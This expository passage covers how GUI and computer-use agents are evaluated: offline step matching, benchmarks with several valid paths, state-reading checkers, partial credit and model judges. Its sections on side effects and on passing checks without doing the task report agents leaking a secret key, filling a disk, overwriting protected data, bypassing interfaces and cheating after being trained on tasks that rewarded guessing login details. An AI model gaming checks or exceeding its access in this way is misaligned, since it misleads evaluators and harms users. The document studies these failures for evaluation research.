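where $\tau$ sets how quickly the score falls. For any positive $\tau$, a nearer tap scores higher than a farther one. Typed text gets a separate score based on edit distance.

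*GUICourse* (2024), a set of training data and tests for GUI agents, scores similarity and success separately. The action score measures how similar the predicted action is to the reference, while the success rate measures whether it serves the same function. A nearly right action can therefore get partial credit without counting as a success. The evaluator checks a click by comparing element IDs or measuring the distance between points, depending on the data.

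No published study appears to have scored the same predictions both by TF-IDF and by type, position and text. The closest is *BacktrackAgent* (2025), a paper on a phone agent that detects and undoes its errors. It defines one step score based on position and another based on text, and illustrates them with three short tasks. Of the ten steps in these tasks, seven match by position and six by text. In one task, three of the four steps match under each score, but the step that fails is different, so two scores can have equal totals and still disagree on individual steps.

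This worked example doesn't show how often the two scores disagree in practice. Rescoring FedMABench's saved responses would measure this without rerunning any agents. The evaluator would need to find each named button on its recorded screen, convert it to a position, and count how many verdicts changed from correct to incorrect and how many from incorrect to correct.

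## When the recorded path is not the only right one

Scoring type, position and text separately still compares each action with the one a person took in the recording. But most apps offer several ways to do the same task. For example, a user can find a setting through a search box or a menu, and an evaluator who accepts only the recorded choice will mark the other wrong.

### A saved note that fails

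Suppose the notes app has a menu with a "New note" entry and saves a note automatically when the user leaves it. An agent could then complete the notes task in six steps: open Notes, tap the menu icon at (1000, 150), tap "New note", type "Boston to Paris", press back and declare the task complete. In a running app this saves the right note, so the task counts as done.

An agent with the same habits does much worse on the recorded screens:

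| Recorded screen | Reference action | Agent's action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home screen | OPEN_APP Notes | OPEN_APP Notes | Right |
| List of notes | CLICK (540, 390) | CLICK (1000, 150), the menu icon | Wrong place |
| Empty note | TYPE Boston to Paris | TYPE Boston to Paris | Right |
| Note with its text | CLICK the Save button | NAVIGATE_BACK | Wrong type |
| Saved note | COMPLETE | COMPLETE | Right |

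The menu icon is about 519 pixels from the reference point, outside even the most generous 14% circle. The agent scores 80% on type accuracy and 60% on step success, but 0% on grounding accuracy because it hit neither recorded target, and the episode is scored as a failure.

An agent that does two steps in a different order from the recording may be marked wrong on only one of them. Suppose a shopper has to choose a colour and a storage size, and the recorded person chose the colour first. An agent that starts with the storage size gets that step wrong. The evaluator then shows it the next recorded screen, where the colour is already set, so the agent picks the storage size again and gets the step right. The episode still fails because of the one wrong step.

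*Modular and Multi-Path-Aware Offline Benchmarking for Mobile GUI Agents* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) presents MobiBench, a benchmark of 4,173 phone screens with an average of 2.95 acceptable actions each. The paper concludes that a test with one reference action per screen has up to a 66% chance (1 − 1/2.95) of penalising a valid action. This would hold if agents chose at random among the acceptable actions, but agents and people probably tend to favour the same obvious button.

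Their own results point to a much lower mismatch rate. Their best agent based on GPT-4.1 completed 42.72% of the tasks when any acceptable action counted, and 27.36% when only the recorded action did. About 64% of its successful episodes therefore followed the recorded path throughout. If each valid action had only a 34% chance of matching the recording, that share would be about 1% even for four-step episodes. For episodes of five to eight steps, 64% implies that roughly 5% to 9% of valid steps differed from the recording, which is still enough to fail more than a third of the successful episodes.

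Exact matching also narrowed the measured gap between GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 led by 10.0 points when every acceptable action counted, but by 4.3 points when only the recorded path counted.

### Back on the path after every step

Offline tests can also be too lenient. An agent that taps the search icon by mistake never sees the search page, so the test can't show whether it would notice the mistake and go back.

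Let $a$ be the chance that an attempt contains no errors, and $r$ the chance that the agent recovers and finishes the task after making one. Then

$$\text{task success rate} = a + (1-a)r$$

If its errors are independent, an agent that gets 90% of steps right has an $a$ of about 0.35 over ten steps. Online, it would complete 35% of such tasks if it never recovered and about 68% if it recovered half the time. Its offline scores would be the same in both cases.

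Recordings of successful attempts also contain few of the situations that require recovery. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (SeerRay Team, 2026), about a phone agent trained largely on physical devices, gives expired logins, captchas and permission dialogs as examples. Some recordings do include mistakes. In *Mobile-Bench-v2* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), annotators deliberately opened advertisements during some tasks to test whether an agent could find its way back. But the annotators chose these mistakes, and an agent may make different ones.

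The evaluator also gives the agent a history it might not have produced. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, a paper on training phone agents, write out the difference. With asterisks for recorded screens and actions, and $z_i$ for the agent's reasoning at step $i$, the two histories at step $t$ are

$$H_t^{\text{recorded}} = \{(o_1^*, a_1^*), \dots, (o_{t-1}^*, a_{t-1}^*)\}$$

$$H_t^{\text{own}} = \{(o_1, a_1, z_1), \dots, (o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, z_{t-1})\}$$

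In the notes example, the agent chose the menu at step 2, but its history at step 3 lists a tap on the new-note icon instead. The history also leaves out the agent's reasons for choosing the menu.

An agent's score can depend a good deal on the history it is given. Qu and colleagues found that agents scored slightly higher when the history contained their own matching actions and reasoning. For GUI-Owl-7B, the share of fully correct steps rose as more of the history came from the agent itself, and replacing recent steps helped more than replacing early ones. GPT-4.1's task success on MobiBench also rose, from 32.68% to 42.72%, when Im and colleagues replaced the raw outputs in its history with a short summary of each step.

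Training results suggest that agents can become dependent on a recorded history. Lu and colleagues used the same recordings to train the same model by reinforcement learning in two ways, then tested both versions on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in running Android apps. The model completed 14.9% of the tasks before training, 15.7% after training with recorded histories, and 30.4% after training with its own histories. The second method also rewarded actions for their effect on later steps, so the difference in histories may not explain the whole gap.

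### Accepting several actions on each screen

MobiBench deals with valid alternatives by listing them. It covers 508 tasks in 66 apps, and Im and colleagues built it in four stages:

1. They took tasks and recorded paths from four existing sources, including AndroidWorld. The recorded path became the default.
2. Two AI models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed other actions that might be right on each screen.
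3. Human annotators added missing actions and removed wrong or redundant ones. The project used 27 annotators, none of them experts.
4. Three annotators checked each list independently, and the majority decided.

A step is correct if the agent's action is on the list of accepted actions for that screen, and a task succeeds if every step is correct. Listing these actions takes far less work than recording every valid route. The default paths for the AndroidWorld tasks cover 991 screens, and Im and colleagues estimate that recording all the alternatives would mean visiting about 6,533.

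If the annotators had listed the menu icon and the back key, the agent in the notes example would get all five steps right. But it would never have to find "New note" in the menu, because after each step MobiBench's evaluator shows the next screen on the default path and rewrites the history as if the agent had taken the default action. MobiBench stops penalising valid alternatives, but it doesn't test what the agent does after choosing one. It also fails a task after one wrong action, so it gives no credit for recovery.

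### What the 94.72% agreement measures

Im and colleagues report that MobiBench has 94.72% agreement with human evaluators. This figure comes from one agent, M3A running on GPT-4.1, on 105 tasks from AndroidWorld. Three people judged the agent's attempts in running apps. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent completed according to each method, grouped by how crowded the screens were:

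| Method | Simple | Moderate | Complex | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions only | 20.93 | 6.5 | 29.16 | 16.18 |
| MobiBench | 41.86 | 21.73 | 47.91 | 33.97 |
| AndroidWorld's own checkers | 44.57 | 23.18 | 14.58 | 30.63 |
| Human judges | 46.51 | 24.39 | 17.36 | 32.27 |

The paper gives no formula for agreement, but the relative gap between the overall success rates reproduces the figure to within rounding:

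$$1 - \frac{|33.97 - 32.27|}{32.27} \approx 94.7\%$$

The same formula reproduces the agreement figures for the other two methods, 50.15% for recorded actions only and 94.90% for AndroidWorld's checkers. Because the formula compares averages rather than verdicts on individual tasks, the result would be the same even if MobiBench and the judges had passed entirely different tasks and so disagreed on 66% of them.

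The overall rates are close partly because errors cancel out. MobiBench scored the agent somewhat too low on simple and moderate tasks and much too high on complex ones. MobiBench passed nearly half of the complex tasks, while the judges passed about a sixth. The formula gives −76% for the complex tasks alone, but there were only 16 of them, so the gap is about five tasks.

Im and colleagues attribute that gap to the default paths, which tend to be short and direct. In online tests, an agent that takes a longer route has more chances to go wrong, while MobiBench returns it to the short route. This probably explains part of the gap, but the recorded-actions test also scored the agent higher on complex tasks than the judges did. An agent can pass that test only by never leaving the path, so being returned to it can't have raised that score. Chance, or differences between the recorded and live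 screens, may have contributed to both results.

The improvement over exact matching is much clearer. Accepting only the recorded actions halved this agent's apparent success rate, while MobiBench brought the average close to the online average. It is unknown whether MobiBench would do the same for other agents.

### Following the agent through recorded screens

In *Mobile-Bench-v2*, the agent's actions determine which recorded screen comes next. The screens were collected by a program that explored 49 apps at random, storing each page and where each action led. These records form a graph in which actions link the pages. The agent moves through this graph and succeeds if it reaches the final page within 20 steps for a simple task or 25 for a complex one.

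In the notes example, tapping the menu icon would open the menu, and the agent would then have to choose "New note". If it opened the search page by mistake, it would have to go back. The graph covers these actions only if the program that built it tried them. Judging by the final page could also miss errors. If the graph treated all saved notes as the same page, a note reading "Paris to Boston" would pass. Xu and colleagues partly address this by also scoring key actions along the way.

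Xu and colleagues tested agents on 800 tasks, both on the single recorded path and in the graph, where agents could choose their route. Two of the agents, AppAgent-v1 and MobileAgent-v2, are programs that organise how a general-purpose model plans and acts. With GPT-4o as the model, AppAgent-v1 did better on simple tasks on the recorded path (18.5% to 13.5%), but MobileAgent-v2 did better on them in the graph (25.6% to 19.8%). Xu and colleagues explain that the recorded path supplies a correct history, while in the graph an agent must continue from the results of its own earlier choices. MobileAgent-v2 compares each new screen with what it expected, which helps it notice mistakes. However, the graph test also gave agents extra information for this kind of checking, so the freedom to choose a route was not the only difference between the tests.

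Several success rates fell in the graph, although Xu and colleagues describe performance there as consistently higher. With the model Qwen-VL-Max, AppAgent-v1 dropped from 20.5% to 12.6% on simple tasks. A drop like this is plausible because agents can take other routes in the graph but are no longer corrected after a wrong turn.

### Checking subtasks instead of actions

In *ReachAgent*, Wu and colleagues use the same collection of app pages but define success by subtasks. A "reach" subtask requires the agent to get to a certain page by any route, and an "operate" subtask requires it to do something specific there. To add a product to a shopping cart, the agent must reach the product's page, tap "Add to cart", select the requested version and confirm. It can find the product through search or by browsing the catalogue, and it can still succeed if it looks at other versions first.

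In the notes example, the subtasks might be to reach an empty note, type the text and save it. The menu route would pass. Saving with the back key would pass only if the third subtask were "save the note" rather than "tap Save", so whoever writes the subtasks still decides which alternatives count.

ReachAgent completed all the subtasks in 46.37% of its 2,689 test tasks, but it matched every recorded position in 38.75% and every recorded text in 33.06%. The subtask measure counts about 205 more tasks as successful than position matching does. Exact matching understated success in this case, but all three measures rank the paper's five trained agents in the same order.

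This measure needs data on paths other than the recorded one, so Wu and colleagues couldn't use it on their second test set, which has only one path per task.

### Offline scores beside online success

A more direct check is to compare the same agents' offline scores with their success in running apps. Qu and colleagues did this for six models. Their "semi-online" score uses recorded screens but puts the agent's own matching steps into the history. All figures are percentages:

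| Model | Offline step success | Semi-online step success | AndroidWorld task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.09 | 76.16 | 65.9 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 70.95 | 71.66 | 67.0 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.49 | 67.37 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.39 | 62.84 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.68 | 55.93 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.52 | 57.66 | 52.0 |

The offline score separates the three strongest models from the rest, but it puts the last two in the wrong order. Qwen2.5-VL-3B is about two points ahead of Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking offline and 39 points behind it online. One possible reason is that Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking reasons before it acts. Qu and colleagues found that explicit reasoning made the first attempt at a step less reliable but helped when a model had eight attempts. An offline test scores only the first attempt, whereas a running app often lets the agent try again.

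Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 meaning identical order. It is 0.66 between the offline and online scores and 0.77 between the semi-online and online scores. The improvement comes entirely from the last two models swapping places. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so these results are weak evidence for either score.

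Lu and colleagues report that their own score, which keeps the agent's history and ends the episode at the first mismatch, matches online success much more closely than ordinary offline scores do. They measure the match with $R^2$, the share of the variation in online success that a fitted line accounts for. Their score has an $R^2$ of 0.934 with AndroidWorld success, compared with 0.470 for ordinary offline scores on AndroidControl and 0.398 for those on GUI Odyssey.

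The figure of 0.934 warrants caution. The paper's main results give both its own score and AndroidWorld success for 11 agents, six of which are Qwen2.5-VL-7B or versions of it. A straight line fitted to all 11 has an $R^2$ of only about 0.60 if the score is average progress through each task, and 0.49 if it is the share of tasks completed. The published value may come from a selection of agents or a different kind of fit. Online scores also vary with the set-up. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 22.0% of AndroidWorld's tasks with one prompt and 14.9% with another, while its progress score changed by only 0.6 points.

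GUI-Owl-7B has an AndroidWorld success rate of 66.4% in Qu and colleagues' table, but Im and colleagues found that it completed none of MobiBench's tasks. When they left out the steps for opening an app and ending the task, it completed 36.22%. They suggest that the model had seen too few examples of those two actions in training. But an agent that completes two thirds of AndroidWorld's tasks can presumably do both, so it seems more likely that its output didn't match the actions MobiBench expected.

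Fan and colleagues tested Bel, the method that sometimes replaces an agent's first choice with another of its samples, both offline and live. In the main offline comparison, on recorded screens, it raised the average step success of three agents by 2.8 to 12.1 points. In live tests with two other agents on AndroidWorld and on MiniWoB++, a set of 92 small tasks, task success rose significantly in all four combinations of agent and benchmark. Because the live agents were not among the original three, these results don't provide a correlation between offline and live scores, but they do show an offline improvement carrying over to running apps.

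In offline tests, Bel significantly outperformed a method that used the model Qwen3-VL-8B to judge the candidate actions, for all three agents. This advantage was less clear in live tests, where the paper reports a significant lead in only one of the four combinations.

### Why offline tests are still useful

Offline tests are repeatable because every agent sees the same screens. In a running app, an update, a pop-up or data left over from an earlier attempt can change the result. Offline tests are also quicker to run and easier to set up. Im and colleagues found that online testing took about five times as long, and AndroidWorld's checkers required 17,458 lines of code for 116 tasks.

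Recorded tests are also safer, because a wrong tap can't place an order, send a message or delete a file. Researchers can therefore test an untried agent on payment pages and private accounts. Recordings can also include commercial apps that won't run on an emulated phone. Many online tests use simpler apps instead. For example, the AndroidWorld screens in MobiBench average 28 elements, compared with 35 to 42 for the other three sources.

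Finally, offline tests show which part of an action went wrong, which a failed task alone doesn't reveal. They also provide more data. At a success rate of 50%, one run of 116 tasks has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, while 2,000 independent steps would have a margin of about two. Steps from the same episode are not fully independent, so the advantage is smaller, but a developer comparing two versions of an agent can still detect improvements that a single online run would miss.

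## Scoring whole tasks by the state they leave behind

In most online benchmarks, a checker tests whether the final state or answer meets the goal. The agent can take any route, but the task success rate is only as accurate as the checker.

### One test from start to finish

An online test of the notes task would go like this:

1. The evaluator puts the phone into a known state, for example with two saved notes and the home screen showing, and clears the agent's history.
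2. The agent receives the instruction and the first screen.
3. The agent acts until it declares the task complete or reaches the step limit.
4. The checker inspects the phone and returns 1 or 0.
5. The evaluator deletes the new note, or restores a saved copy of the whole phone, before the next task.

*AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows this pattern for 557 tasks in simulated copies of 17 popular phone apps. It restores the app's starting data before each task and allows 50 steps.

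Other benchmarks set very different step limits. *ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents in live phone apps, allows 15 steps. *MobileBench-OL* allows three times as many steps as a person needs, and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, allows 500. A step can also hold more than one action, so the same limit is looser for an agent that can batch its actions. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks when it sent one action per step and 18.2% when it could send several. In the second case, it averaged 597 actions in 161 steps.

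A running system also keeps changing while the agent chooses its next action. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, a pop-up moves around a hotel booking page. The agent clicks where the close button was in the screenshot, but the button has already moved. An offline test would count that click as a hit.

Resetting is harder in live apps because the evaluator can't restore a company's servers. After each round of tests, *MobileBench-OL* has a reliable agent carry out 255 reverse tasks, such as turning off a display mode that the tested agent turned on. These succeed more than 90% of the time, which could still leave up to about 25 settings wrong for the next agent.

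Some actions can't be reversed, such as a daily sign-in. For that task, the checker accepts either a tap on "Sign In" or a screen showing "Signed in today", so the second agent tested that day only has to open the right page.

### A checker for the notes task

Suppose the checker can read the notes app's database, where each note has a title and a body. The simplest version searches for the text:

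```python
def check(after):
    for note in after:
        if "Boston to Paris" in note.body:
            return 1
    return 0
```

A check that only looks for a note containing "Boston to Paris" passes an agent that opens an old note about a dentist's appointment, replaces its contents with that text and saves it, even though the user has lost the original note. It also passes an agent that does nothing, if a matching note from an earlier run is still on the phone.

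The same checker can fail a correct run. If the agent types the text into the title field, the user sees the note they asked for, but the checker returns 0 because the note's body is empty.

A better checker compares the notes before and after the run:

```python
def check(before, after):
    added = [n for n in after if n not in before]
    kept = all(n in after for n in before)
    if not kept or len(added) != 1:
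        return 0
    text = clean(added[0].title + " " + added[0].body)
    return int(text == "boston to paris")
```

Here `clean` converts capitals to lower case and removes extra spaces and a final full stop. This version judges all three runs correctly, but it can wrongly fail a run in which the agent only looks at an old note. If the app records when the user last opened each note, looking at the note changes its record, and the checker treats that as a change to the note.

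### How checker errors distort a score

Let $s$ be the share of tasks the agent really completes, $f$ the share of those successes that the checker fails, and $p$ the share of failures that it passes. The reported score is

$$\text{reported success} = s(1-f) + (1-s)p$$

With $f$ at 10% and $p$ at 5%, an agent that completes a third of the tasks gets the right score, because the two kinds of error cancel out. An agent that completes 90% would score 81.5%, a perfect agent 90%, and an agent that completes nothing 5%.

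Wrongly failed runs therefore matter more as agents improve. A benchmark whose checkers seemed accurate enough when agents were weak can score strong agents well below their real level.

### WebArena, OSWorld and AndroidWorld

Three benchmarks set the pattern for checking outcomes in running systems:

| | WebArena | OSWorld | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 812 | 369 | 116 |
| Setting | Self-hosted websites | Desktop computer | 20 Android apps |
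| What the checker reads | The agent's answer, the final page or the site's data | Files, settings and the state of apps | The state of the device and its apps, including databases |
| Human success rate | 78% | 72% | 80% |

Reading the state directly takes a lot of work. AndroidWorld's checkers average about 150 lines of code per task.

Many WebArena tasks are questions, so the checker must evaluate an answer instead of a changed state. One of its tests passes any answer that contains a required phrase, so it has the same problems as other ways of comparing texts by their words. If the question is when an alarm will ring and the required phrase is "7:00", then "17:00" passes because it contains those characters. "There is no alarm at 7:00" also passes, but "seven o'clock" fails. A corrected version of the benchmark, WebArena Verified, replaced these phrase searches with comparisons suited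 to the type of answer. Feng and colleagues ask for a structured answer, such as a count, a price or a chosen option, which makes such mistakes less likely.

Searching for a phrase is safer when the checker looks only in the field where the phrase should appear. For a task about a subway route, *MobileBench-OL* requires "South Railway Station" in the start field and "Fengtai Station" in the end field. The reversed route fails, although TF-IDF similarity would score it as identical. However, a longer name that contains the required words, such as a stop called "Fengtai Station East", would still pass.

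Both WebArena and OSWorld include impossible tasks. On WebArena the agent has to answer that the task is impossible, and on OSWorld it has to declare failure. These make up 30 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, so an agent that always declared failure immediately would score 8.1%. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) instead includes infeasible subgoals within longer tasks, so it can test how an agent reacts to an obstacle partway through.

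Agents now score above the human baseline on OSWorld. Gentic.news gives that baseline as 72.4% and reports that a July 2025 revision, OSWorld-Verified, fixed more than 300 bugs in the tasks. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* ranked Intelligence-Indeed Agent first at 90.2%. Claude Fable 5, working from the screen alone, scored 86.0%. The human figure dates from the original version, so people might also do better on the corrected tasks.

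### Longer tasks and the scores of late 2026

The tasks behind those scores are short. A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, while the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit a travel expenses claim. It follows a guide, collects receipts from an email account, matches them with bank charges, and finds the employee's details in an old report. While the agent is working, a new email changes the claim.

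When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, though it had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes. The paper gives no human success rate, but two annotators worked through each task from start to finish, and the team removed tasks that remained infeasible or ambiguous.

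Scores rose quickly over the following months. The table combines results from *OSWorld 2.0*, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, and a list kept by the company Steel.dev. The partial score gives credit for unfinished tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | Who ran the test | Fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's authors | 20.6 | 54.8 |
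| Simular Sai | Simular | 28.25 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.43 | 68.31 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0 | 66.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not listed | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, corrected tasks | 39.6 | 75.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, corrected tasks | 41.7 | 77.9 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest scores, but they come from a corrected set of tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the rest. Claude Opus 5 appears twice, and its full completion rate differs by eight points between the two tests. GPT-6 Astra's score covers only a subset of the tasks. The subset is called "offline", although the agent still acts in a running system.

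Agents also differ in how long they take and how much they cost to run. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. In the original tests, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or roughly $7,800 for one full run of the benchmark.

### Corrections after release

*OSWorld 2.0* checked its tasks in three stages before release. A coding agent wrote tests for each checker, two people did the task, and several strong agents attempted it to reveal unexpected solutions. The checks were meant to find checkers that passed wrong results or failed correct ones. For example, one task asks for the shortest walking route, but its checker looks only at the places along the way, so a driving route also earns credit. Harmless formatting differences could cause a correct result to fail.

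The benchmark still needed corrections within a few months. The authors issued a new release in August 2026 and then fixed more tasks. Anthropic reported further faults in the set-up and grading scripts, corrected them, and tested its older models again. Here are their partial scores before and after, with the earlier figures as listed by Steel.dev:

| Model | Earlier score | Score on corrected tasks | Change |
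|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6 | 75.4 | +4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.1 | 72.9 | +6.8 |

The models hadn't changed, and for Claude Opus 5 the screen resolution, step limit and grading model were also the same, so most of its gain probably came from the corrections. That gain is about twice the 2.5-point gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on the corrected tasks, so comparing scores from different releases could easily reverse a ranking.

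The corrected scores still reflect safeguards as well as the models themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 ran with its production safeguards on, and any task on which they intervened counted as zero.

### Credit for unfinished tasks

A checker that returns only 1 or 0 treats an agent that did nothing the same as one that made a single mistake after an hour's work. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore divides each task into checkpoints, 27.25 on average. If checkpoint $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $c_k$ is 1 when the final state satisfies it and 0 otherwise, the task's score is

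$$\text{partial score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The checkpoints apply to the final state in any order, so the agent can still choose its route. A few need a judgement that a simple program can't make, so an AI model evaluates those.

The average partial score mixes finished and unfinished tasks. If $b$ is the share of tasks completed in full and $u$ is the average partial score on the others, then

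$$\text{average partial score} = b + (1-b)u$$

For Claude Fable 5.1, $u$ is (77.9 − 41.7)/58.3, so it satisfied about 62% of the weighted checkpoints on the tasks it didn't finish. For Claude Opus 4.8 in the original test, the figure is about 43%.

Partial scores and full completion rates can rank agents differently. When both could batch their actions, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). According to Steel.dev, giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 more time to reason raised its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5%, while its full completion rate fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

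Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because it distinguishes between them better, while the research group Epoch AI charts full completion. Partial scores are more useful to developers for detecting progress. Full completion is usually closer to what matters to a user, since an expenses claim with one wrong amount may be rejected.

Partial credit also depends on how the parts of a task relate to each other. The tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* have an average of 9.2 subgoals, and the agent has to finish the earlier ones before it can attempt the later ones. In a task with nine equally weighted subgoals, an agent that gets stuck on the second earns 11% and one that gets stuck on the last earns 89%, though their mistakes may have been equally small.

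*MobileBench-OL* gives partial credit for meeting sub-conditions, which are rules about elements on the screen and the agent's taps. For example, to change an avatar to a random picture, the agent has to tap "Change Avatar" and then "Shuffle". The partial-credit score is the share of sub-conditions met, regardless of how the attempt ends. An agent that meets them all but never declares the task complete gets the full score, although the attempt counts as a failure in the success rate.

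Every successful run must satisfy all of these rules, and every failed run must break at least one. The benchmark's makers tested the rules on at least five sample runs per task, which catches common mistakes but misses many rarer ones. If a flaw shows up in one run out of five, the chance that five independent runs all miss it is $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

### When the final screen isn't enough

The final screen doesn't always show that a task went wrong. Yang and colleagues give the example of buying the cheapest wireless mouse. One agent sorts the products by price and picks the first, while another picks a mouse more or less at random. Both end on a purchase page showing a wireless mouse, so a checker that looks only for such a page passes both.

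ProBench separates tasks that can be scored from the final screen alone, such as looking up an account balance, from tasks that also require certain steps along the way. For the second kind, a program records what the agent tapped, and an AI model judges those actions together with the final screen. Agents scored lower on the second kind.

Requiring a particular step can bring back the problem of the single recorded path, where an agent fails for completing the task another way. If the checker requires sorting by price, for example, it would fail an agent that scrolled through every mouse and compared the prices. Checkers need to inspect the process partly because they have limited access to the app. One that could read the shop's catalogue could instead test whether any cheaper wireless mouse was available.

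The agent UI-R1-E-3B scored zero on task completion in the ProBench tests because it never signalled that it had finished, even when it had done everything else correctly. Yang and colleagues link this to its training data, which lacked examples of the COMPLETE action. The score is accurate for someone who needs an agent that stops when the task is done, but it is weak evidence of how well the agent can operate apps.

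Some stronger agents also continue after finishing a task. *OSWorld-Pro* reports that Claude Opus 5 occasionally took irrelevant actions after achieving every subgoal, sometimes for more than 50 steps. Each extra action could spoil the finished task before the checker runs.

### Side effects

A checker normally tests what the user asked for, so it can easily miss damage elsewhere. The first notes checker passed an agent that destroyed an old note, and agents can do harm in many more ways on real tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* adds side-effect checks to some of its tasks and reports safety separately. In one case, an agent uploaded a software project as requested but included a file containing a secret access key. In another, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and ended up filling the disk.

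An evaluator can't list every kind of damage in advance. Comparing the whole system before and after a run would catch more of it, but apps constantly write logs, temporary files and timestamps, so the evaluator has to decide which changes to ignore. A comparison limited to the user's computer would also miss a leaked key, because the harm happens on another server.

### Passing the check without doing the task

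An agent can also satisfy the checker in a way the task's author didn't intend. It might edit a hidden file, call a website's internal functions or change data stored in the browser. In the notes task, an agent with command-line access could write "Boston to Paris" straight into the app's database, and the final state would be the same as if it had used the screen.

Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The user has the note, so it may be a good solution for them, but the test no longer shows whether the agent can operate the app. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) openly gives its agent a command line alongside the mouse and keyboard on OSWorld 2.0, so its results measure something different from the results of an agent that has only the screen.

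Even without such a declared set-up, agents often avoid the interface. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about evenly between those and the screen. *OSWorld 2.0* examined 216 attempts by these two models and found that agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted an app's hidden state in about 14%. These figures include risky shortcuts as well as attempts to get round the task, so they aren't rates of cheating.

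Shortcuts can also produce wrong results. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

Weak checkers also cause problems in training, because the agent learns whatever the checker rewards. Anthropic found that some computer-use tasks it had trained Claude Fable 5.1 on had accidentally rewarded guessing login details. The model then cheated in related ways on computer-use tasks that were not part of the training. The company audited all its computer-use training environments and removed the affected ones from later training runs.

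### Live apps or simulated ones

Live apps show what users face, but two agents may not get the same test. Feng and colleagues point out that search suggestions can differ between phones, and a product that one agent can add to the cart may be unavailable to the next. Advertisements and recommendations also change. If one agent scores a few points higher, differences in the app may explain part of the gap.

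Their simulated apps start every run with the same data. A coding agent wrote the first version of each from a description and screenshots, and human developers tested and corrected it. Because they control the data behind each app, they can check directly whether the GUI agent sent the message or placed the order.

The best of the 19 agents tested, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 50.27% of the tasks, and the fourth-best completed only four fewer tasks. Every agent failed the same 159 tasks (28.55%). Many of these may simply be difficult, but they are also the first tasks to inspect for broken checkers, since a checker that can never return 1 would fail every agent.

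A simulated app includes only the features that its tasks need, and AppSim-Bench also removes the disruptions that make live tests hard to repeat. An agent that does well in the simulation may struggle in the real app, which has more menus to navigate and where an advertisement can cover the button it needs.

*MobileBench-OL* keeps the live apps, including ones that require an account, and runs them on real phones. In one part of the benchmark, each step has a 20% chance of an added disruption, which can be a pop-up, a slow page, a repeated action or an action that has no effect. A five-step task therefore has a 67% chance of at least one disruption. This tests whether agents can cope, but one agent may get an easier run than another unless both face the same disruptions at the same points.

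*OSWorld 2.0* hosts its own versions of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, so their layouts don't change over time and they don't block automated visitors. In ten of the tasks, new messages arrive while the agent works, as they would in an office, but the evaluator controls these changes.

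## Letting an AI model judge success

A checker needs access to the final state or a known right answer, and many tasks have neither. An evaluator can't read an airline's database to see whether the agent made a booking, and the cheapest flight may change within the hour. A request for a sofa that suits a small room has many acceptable answers. In the 130 tasks of *Mind2Web 2*, agents search the live web and write long answers with citations, and no fixed answer key could cover all the acceptable answers.

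Tasks on live websites also go out of date. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference paths.

People can judge such attempts from the recorded screens and actions, but this is slow and expensive. Careerflow charges $3,500 for human judgements of one agent's attempts at 300 web tasks, or almost $12 per task, according to its *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* page. Many evaluators therefore use a model judge, an AI model that reads the record of an attempt and decides whether the agent did the task.

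### What the judge receives and returns

The simplest judges get the task, the list of actions and the final screenshot. That is enough for the notes task if the last screen shows the saved note, but not for buying the cheapest mouse, where the evidence is on earlier screens. Giving the judge every screenshot avoids this problem, but a long episode can have more than 100 of them, possibly more than the model can handle.

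WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues developed for web tasks, selects screenshots in three steps:

1. A model turns the task into key points. For the notes task, these might be that the note is new, reads "Boston to Paris" and has been saved.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Only screenshots that reach a set rating go on to the next step.
3. The model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and returns "success" or "failure".

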